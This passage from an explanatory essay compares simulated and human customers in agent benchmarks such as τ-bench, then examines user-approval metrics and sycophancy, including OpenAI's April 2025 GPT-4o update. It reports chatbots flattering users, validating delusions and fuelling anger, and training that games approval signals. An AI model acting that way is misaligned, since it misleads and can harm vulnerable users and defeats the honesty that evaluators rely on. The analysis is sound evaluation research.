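where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent with four successes in five attempts has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^2 is only 6/10, or 60%. GPT-4o, the best agent they tested, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. This matters to a company that handles the same request thousands of times. It would be very hard to measure with human testers, because nobody can come to the same task fresh eight times.

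Newer benchmarks also use simulated customers. In *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers a range of services, a model plays the customer, so no person takes part while the test runs.

A τ-bench score relies on two proxies. The test uses a simulated customer instead of a person, which limits its context realism, and it judges whether the customer's need was met by comparing databases, which limits its requirement realism. Each proxy needs to be compared separately with real people.

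### People in place of the simulated customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made both comparisons. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2), the tasks and the success check stayed the same.

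The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations. Its success rate was lower than with people for four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated task descriptions, not to greater realism.

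The simulated customers behaved differently from people in ways that probably helped the agent. The table shows the share of customer messages with each feature.

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
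| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

One task involves returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to complete the return. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The participant told it twice, bluntly, that it had the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested a booking to start with.

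Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. This may explain the higher success rate, since a customer who volunteers every detail saves the agent from asking. But the study compared whole conversations and did not vary the simulated customers' habits one at a time, so it can't show which differences raised the success rate.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) present some evidence in *Lost in Simulation* on where the extra failures come from. They ran a similar comparison on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the person was at fault, for example because they misunderstood something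 or asked for only part of what the task required.

The experiment itself probably caused some of those failures. A real customer knows what they want, but a participant has to remember it from a page of instructions. If the participant forgets to ask for a second exchange, the final database is wrong and the agent is marked as failing, even though it did everything the participant asked. But Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which participants played their part badly, which may have raised the success rate. Results with real customers could therefore be better or worse, as with the role-players in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. Still, the participants and the models worked from the same task descriptions, so the study is good evidence that the models are unusually easy customers to serve.

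### The User-Sim Index and what it averages

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores, each out of 100, into the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D terms measure how closely simulated customers resemble people in their communication style, the information they give, the way they seek clarification, and their reactions to errors. Each combines several habits. If M is the simulator's figure for a habit and H is the human figure, the score for that habit is

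100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o scores about 7 out of 100 for very short messages, where the figures are 1.0% and 29.0%, and about 48 for politeness. The Eval term measures how closely a model's answers to a survey about the conversation match people's answers.

Here, *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, calculated separately for tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds with people in 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If it succeeds with simulated customers in 100% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, its overall success rate is still 60%, but the simulator's ECE is 0.20.

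The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of participants with each other in the same way and got 92.7. The table shows some of the index's parts for four of the models.

| Who played the customer | Communication style (D1) | Reaction to errors (D4) | ECE (lower is better) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
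| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 59.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not write much like a customer, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to the rates with human users as the rates for different groups of people were to each other. The rates with GPT-3.5 Turbo were about four times as far off, yet it has the higher index. This can happen because ECE has so little weight in the average that the large difference in ECE between these two models changes the index by only about four points. A developer who wants to estimate how often an agent will succeed should look at ECE, because the index could easily lead them to the wrong simulator. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and advise reporting its parts separately.

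The D terms are averages over many conversations, so a simulator can score well on them even if individual customers behave absurdly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, by a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), tested how much such measures miss by introducing ten faults into simulated users, such as telling them to approve broken work, pursue a different goal, or favour one particular agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not reliably fall for any of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six.

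This result is slightly unfair to the index, because the users in these tests were building things like websites and games with an agent, rather than returning purchases such as water bottles. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team had also chosen those faults. The most instructive result was a failure of these measures, whose scores for resemblance to the real population rose when the team made simulated users stop too early. The unaltered simulator's conversations were longer than those of real users, so cutting them short brought their average length closer to the human average.

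### When the success check and the customer disagree

After each conversation in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. They reported success in at most 67% of those it had marked as passes, and judged the other 33% failed or only partly successful. So participants were no more likely to report success when the agent had passed the check. They also rated efficiency and other aspects of the conversation nearly the same for passes and failures.

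The 70.6% doesn't show that the check is usually wrong, because customers cannot see the company's database. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong card and then says everything is done, the customer will probably report a success, and the automatic failure is correct. In other cases, the agent may have solved the problem in a legitimate way that the task's author did not expect. Some disagreements may also come from mistakes in the benchmark. A 2025 audit found problems with both the tasks and the scoring in this version of τ-bench, and Zhou and colleagues left the tasks unchanged so that people and models would face the same ones. Nobody has established how many disagreements have each cause, so the 70.6% is better evidence that the check and the customer measure different things than that the check is unreliable.

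Part of the difference arises because the check scores every outcome as a pass or a fail. Agents have to refuse some requests. For example, one τ-bench customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, so the agent should say so and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The survey had a separate answer for tasks that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations in this category had passed the check. The company would regard most of these as good service, but the customer did not get what they asked for, and a score of 1 does not distinguish them from a completed exchange.

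When a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, an agent that misunderstood the request and did nothing can also pass. A score of 0 can mean either that the agent did nothing useful or that it completed four out of five changes. A developer could learn much more by counting completed tasks, partly completed tasks, correct refusals and wrong refusals separately.

A model judge can evaluate a conversation in more detail than a database comparison can. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations on the same survey as the participants, and it rated the experience much too favourably. On whether the agent felt like a human, which had three possible answers, its average rating was 1.11 steps higher than the participants', more than half the length of the scale. On willingness to use the agent again, which had five possible answers, its average was 0.83 steps higher. But it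 rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did, by 0.15.

The judge may have rated the agent higher than participants did partly because it didn't have to search for an order number or repeat itself when the agent misunderstood. The chat window may also have contributed to the gap, because it showed participants the agent's intermediate steps, which a few found wordy. A small sample of human ratings could correct a bias like this if it were the same for every agent, but a study with only one agent can't establish that.

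Training may help with the ratings too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulators' ratings with those of real users in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators trained to give ratings agreed with the users more closely than models only given instructions, whatever their size.

### Which customers the simulation represents

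Zhou and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, and 89% of them mostly spoke English. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to find out whether one simulated customer can represent them all. Each participant worked through four of the 18 tasks.

Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained clear after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With a simulated customer, the agent succeeded in 50% of the same tasks. That is close to the rate for the first group but more than ten points above the rate for the second, so a company that tested only with the simulator would not find out that its agent served some customers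 worse.

The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, they can't tell whether the agent had trouble with the dialect itself or with something else that differed between the groups. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

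Seshadri and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. They sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then compared those same results with the human ones. On tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. But an agent that normally completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks would land in the hardest group by chance. Success rates on those tasks would then rise in any new set of conversations, even with the same simulator. The comparison between groups of people does not have this problem, because every group drew on the same tasks.

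An agent's score can also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulator, the same agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference could easily change which of two agents a company buys, so scores from different simulators are not comparable.

### Calibrating simulators on human conversations

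The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration when something went wrong. The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do. Its ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

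Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results too. Telling the simulator to limit its politeness brought success rates closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, and further from those of the other groups. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

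Several groups have therefore started building simulators from recorded human conversations, much as Liao and Xiao recommended in 2023. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on such conversations, including some in which users had explained what they were thinking. They also trained it to show 13 difficult habits, such as hiding its real criteria, changing its demands partway through and refusing to clarify. On τ-bench its ECE was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.208 for Claude Opus 5. This suggests that newer general-purpose models are still not realistic customers without special training.

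The size of that improvement is uncertain. Phan and colleagues' agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when the three newest general-purpose models played the customer. They compare this with a rate of 63.6% for human customers, which is exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If they took the human figure from that earlier study, part of the gap may be due to the newer agent, which might also do better with people. A simulator that matched the old figure would then be a more difficult customer than real people are.

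These results are another example of how an average can mislead. On a five-part version of the User-Sim Index, MIMESIS scored 80.2 and an earlier simulator, Osim-8B, scored 80.4. Osim-8B was better at imitating how people write, but its ECE was 0.135, about twice that of MIMESIS.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) avoided mismatched agents by using GPT-5.2 and 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. Its system, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers describing how the customer behaved, then turns the numbers into written instructions for whichever model plays the customer. The table shows how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers was from its rate with human customers, in percentage points.

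| Model playing the customer | With CUE's instructions | With no personality instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12 | 21 |

CUE improved the result with one model, made no difference with another and made it worse with the third. It did better than most of the other methods of giving simulated customers a personality, several of which were worse than using no personality. One of them, PPol, scored 0.89 with Gemini on a measure of natural behaviour, against 0.57 for CUE, but its designers had optimised it for something very similar to that measure. PPol also put the agent's success rate 34 points away from the rate with human customers. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that developers need to check success rates directly, because a simulated customer who seems more human may still be too easy or too difficult.

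Predicting the outcomes of individual conversations is harder still. CUE's best score for predicting whether the agent would succeed with a particular person on a particular task was 0.62, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

These studies all checked their simulators against people playing a role. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) instead trained very small models on about 87,000 real technical support conversations from a telecommunications company. Sixteen of the company's employees then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best model almost exactly as realistic as real customers, and GPT-4o mini as the least realistic model tested.

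As a judge, GPT-4o mini gave its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52. A developer who relied on this judge would have chosen the simulator that people found least convincing. But the employees must have missed some differences between the best model and real customers, because a trained classifier could tell their conversations apart 97.7% of the time. The study did not test whether an agent would succeed equally often with these simulated customers and real ones.

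### Using simulators and people together

Zhou and colleagues want developers to keep using simulation. A simulator can run thousands of conversations overnight and repeat them after every change to the agent, which makes it useful for finding faults and measuring consistency. Yao and colleagues note that a simulated customer's mistakes are not always a flaw in the test. In one of their tasks, the customer didn't check the features of a lamp the agent recommended before accepting it. Real customers do this too, and a good agent should cope with it.

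Simulators could also be useful for comparing agents, even if they make the tasks too easy. If every agent scored about 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people, the best agent would still come first. It is unclear whether all agents gain by a similar amount, because the human comparisons on τ-bench each used only one agent. An agent that is very good at getting information from vague customers would gain little from a simulated customer who volunteers everything, and could lose its lead over a weaker agent.

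Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared rankings of several agents in their tests with people building websites and games. Of six simulators, the one that behaved most like the real users did not produce the ranking that best matched those users' reactions. A developer choosing between agents therefore can't assume that the most lifelike simulator will give the best ranking.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for a broad first comparison of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each type of service and includes easy and hard cases. The developer should report whether the agents rank in the same order in both tests. The people should resemble the company's customers, since an agent that does well with one group may do much worse with another.

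## Chat assistants: user approval

The developer of a chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users can evaluate it on real conversations, without anyone playing the customer. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after reading a reply. The developer can also run an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Both measures come from people using the product for their own purposes, so their context realism is about as high as it can be.

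Users may approve of a response that doesn't give them what they need. Suppose Tom has quarrelled with his brother and asks the assistant whether to send an angry message. If it tells him that he has every right to be angry, he will probably press thumbs up. But Tom needs a fair view of the quarrel, and he may not find out whether he got one until his brother answers.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. It is a serious problem for anyone who measures approval, because people often like it.

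### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company updates its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

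The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably increased sycophancy further because it can favour agreeable replies.

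OpenAI then put the new version through its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
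| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, which these checks missed. The company's Model Spec, a published guide to how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. But nobody had written a release test for it or asked the expert testers to look for it. When a few experts were uneasy about the model despite its good metrics, OpenAI relied on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

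The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

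Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, investigated the same events for the New York Times. As The Decoder summarises their report, the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. In its milder account, OpenAI mentions users' positive reactions in general and says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the metrics outweighed it.

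The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, because worrying emails from users began reaching OpenAI in March and the version it restored also had problems with sycophancy. But the cases point to another weakness of approval scores. Even if all of these people pressed thumbs down, they would make no visible difference to an average over hundreds of millions of users, and someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well press thumbs up.

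### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

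The second result is stronger evidence because the messages came from ordinary use, but the sycophancy score is also a proxy. If the same kind of grader produces both the training reward and the test result, a model can improve on both by avoiding only the flattery that the grader detects, while still telling people what they want to hear in other ways.

OpenAI has since extended its tests to related problems. For an October 2025 update, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for such conversations (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025)). The accompanying tests deliberately use hard cases, so their error rates do not measure how often the model fails in normal use.

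OpenAI piloted a method for GPT-5.4 Thinking that comes closer than user approval to measuring what people need. The company took people's conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This keeps most of the realism of user feedback without relying on users' approval. It can't show where a conversation with the new model would have led, because the users were talking to the old one.

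### Do people benefit from the replies they prefer?

OpenAI's account explains how a sycophantic model passed its tests, but does not measure how such a model affects its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied those effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

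That figure is easy to misread. It appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results from three collections of messages:

- **General advice:** 3,027 questions. Human advisers, who were Reddit users and newspaper columnists, endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher.
- **Disputes:** 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these the community had decided that they were, but the models took the poster's side in 51%.
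- **Harmful acts:** 6,560 statements about things like forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

The human rate for the disputes is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the community had sided against the poster. Any second judge would sometimes disagree with the community, so not all of the 51% is flattery. However, Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used other human judges. The other two rates count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the typical model left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. In a 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers also counted the remaining replies in other ways, and the models still endorsed the actions more often than people did.

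The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may no longer hold. Cheng and colleagues' three experiments with 2,405 people are more likely to stay relevant, because they concern how people react to sycophancy. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was told to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

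The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale. Repairing the conflict means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
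| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A developer choosing between the two kinds of reply by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those written after critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Many users described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they couldn't easily have corrected for the flattery.

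The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from the critical chatbot, which was instructed to find fault with everyone. In the live chats, nobody checked who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The community had judged the imagined disputes, which gives them a clearer standard, but the participants had nothing at stake in them.

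Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. The study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. The sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people, so the evidence of harm is modest. Still, it suggests that ratings and benefits can conflict even when flattery is compared with neutral responses rather than criticism.

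Well before chatbots became common, researchers had found that ratings can mislead. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues published *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, a study of explanations that accompany an AI's advice. In one experiment, participants predicted the AI's output from its explanation, a simplified task of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim had called human-grounded. In another, they used the advice to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Results on the prediction task did not predict how well people made decisions. Neither did participants' trust and preferences, even though they had just made those decisions. People could sincerely report being helped when they had not been, like the programmers who believed that AI tools had saved them time.

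### When users do not reward flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best counter-evidence. They gave 1,500 people decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the person's initial leaning.

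A chatbot that slanted its advice towards each user's existing view brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the two groups to end up further apart, as they would if the advice pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The chatbot also made answers slightly more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Even slanted advice contained useful facts and some counterarguments, and people who expect a chatbot to agree with them can discount its agreement.

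Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to be more sycophantic. It reduced the convergence but did not push the groups further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. In this experiment, a developer choosing by user ratings would have picked the better chatbot.

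The difference from Cheng's results probably has two causes. First, people have less pride at stake in a hypothetical portfolio than in a family quarrel, so agreement matters less to them. Second, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery at about the level of commercial models with open disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with an exaggerated amount. People may like flattery only up to a point, which would also fit the backlash against the GPT-4o update. If so, user approval would stop a developer from making a model absurdly sycophantic but would not ensure that its advice is fair.

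### Ratings of real conversations

Unlike these experiments, which recruited people to use a chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were already using one. The researchers looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could *disempower* the user, which they defined as leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. For example, Tom might come to believe that his brother is a narcissist because Claude agreed, or send a message that Claude wrote and then feel that it sounded nothing like him.

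A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to create false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The most common route to false beliefs was sycophantic validation.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the thumbs-up rate in potentially disempowering conversations with the overall rate. They did the same for conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

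| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-ups when the conversation could cause it | Thumbs-ups when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Ratings carry some information about harm, mainly when the user has noticed it. Someone who regrets sending a message on a chatbot's advice can report that the advice was bad, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory thinks it helped them see the truth. Most people also rate a reply before they have acted on it, if they rate it at all.

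The below-average ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify harmful outcomes, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is likely to press thumbs down. Users who were harmed and never came back are missing from the data. Users who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, and there is no way to know how they would have rated a more careful reply. The above-average ratings are stronger evidence because they don't depend on expressions of regret.

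Rather than train on raw ratings, many developers use a *preference model*, which learns to predict which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They took 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies among those kept barely changed as the number of candidates grew, so the preference model neither amplified the problem, as the raw ratings might have led one to expect, nor reduced it.

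### Two ways that optimising a proxy goes wrong

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It covers at least two mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

**Selection** happens when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several versions. Let V be the true benefit of a version to its users and E everything else that affects its approval, such as luck in who took part in the test. The score is

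P = V + E.

Suppose that V and E are independent, that both follow a normal distribution, and that both have a mean of zero, so a version with V = 0 is average. The best estimate of V from the score is the score multiplied by the covariance of V and P, divided by the variance of P. Because V and E are independent, the covariance is just the variance of V, written σV². The expected benefit of a version that scores p is therefore

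E[V given P = p] = p × σV² / (σV² + σE²).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a version that scores 2 has an expected benefit of 1, and a version that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 2. The shortfall grows as the winning score rises. The developer should expect less benefit than the score, but choosing the highest-scoring version is still sensible because a higher score always implies a higher expected benefit.

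Repeating the A/B test with new users removes the part of E that is due to chance. It does not remove a general liking for flattery, which the new users share. And if flattery is what raises E, then E is no longer independent of V. Suppose V has a variance of 1, E has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, meaning that the features that inflate approval tend to reduce the benefit. The fraction becomes

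(1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25,

so a version that scores 2 has an expected benefit of −0.5. Now the developer would do better to choose at random than to pick the winner.

**Substitution** happens when an optimiser raises a score by some easier means than doing what the score is supposed to measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a case of this, in which training exploits the quirks of the people who rate replies instead of improving the replies. Suppose one unit of training effort can go into better help, which raises both approval and benefit by 1, or into flattery, which raises approval by 1.5 and lowers benefit by 0.75. Training that rewards approval will favour flattery. After ten units, approval is up by 15 and benefit is down by 7.5, whereas better help would have raised both by 10.

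User approval can look like an excellent proxy for benefit until someone optimises it. If existing replies differ only in how helpful they are, a study would find that approval predicts benefit perfectly. Training then introduces replies that the study didn't cover. OpenAI was right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that did not make thumbs data safe to train on.

One remedy is to penalise flattery, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If the reward falls by w for each unit of flattery, flattery earns 1.5 − w and better help earns 1, so any penalty above 0.5 makes better help the winning choice. If the grader detects only half of the flattery, the penalty has to exceed 1. If one kind of flattery always escapes the grader, no penalty is large enough, because the optimiser can simply use that kind. (The example also assumes that more flattery always wins more approval. If users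 tire of it, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest, the damage has a limit.)

Both mechanisms applied to the April update. During training, the thumbs signal rewarded replies that users liked, and the A/B test results were then used to help decide whether to release the updated model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* points out that releasing an update only when it improves a metric works much like a step of reinforcement learning, which keeps changes that raise the reward and drops the rest. A company that never trained on user retention could therefore still end up optimising for it. The A/B test was also a poor check on the thumbs signal because both depended on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the test.

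### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

If people prefer a flattering chatbot, it is fair to ask what entitles a company or a researcher to decide that they need something else. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. These are real benefits, and some people may have few other places to get them.

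Users have also defended sycophancy in public. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of the user discussions it analysed were positive about sycophancy. One person argued that validation from ChatGPT had clearly helped a woman through her divorce. VentureBeat reported that many users found GPT-5's reduced flattery jarring, and OpenAI later restored a warmer tone. Researchers also have less evidence for overruling these users than the public debate suggests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied the short-term and long-term consequences of sycophancy, and that discussion of it is almost entirely negative.

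The objection is strongest when the evaluator's criterion depends on a disputable value. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as good, but some relationships are better not repaired. Sharma and colleagues accept a version of this point, arguing that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good.

But evaluators can often criticise approval scores by the users' own standards. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages recognised for themselves that something had gone wrong. Many of Cheng's participants thought they were getting an objective opinion, so their high ratings don't show that they would choose flattery if they recognised it. The people Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed in advance valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from an AI, but wanted practical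 advice about equally from both. The sycophantic chatbot gave them more understanding and validation than the neutral one did, but no more practical advice.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) defines well-being by a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and calls immediate satisfaction an "incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy" for what is valuable. This definition leaves more room for paternalism than relying on users' own regrets, because someone has to decide which outcomes count.

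When a model is trained on approval, one person's thumbs-up changes it for everybody, including users who wanted a frank answer, so users can't each decide for themselves. When OpenAI rolled back the update, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company acknowledged that no single default personality could suit them all. Approval also leaves out people outside the conversation. Tom's brother has a stake in what the chatbot says about him, but he can't rate its answers.

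Letting users choose a personality is a better answer to the objection than training one model on everyone's ratings, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. It works best if warmth and agreement are separate choices. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment gives some reason to think they can be. Siding with participants had a large effect on whether they thought they were right and whether they were willing to make amends, while a warmer tone had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore offer Tom a friendlier assistant without having it take his side. He might feel less understood when it disagreed with him, though, and Ibrahim's participants chose their chatbot largely because it made them feel understood.

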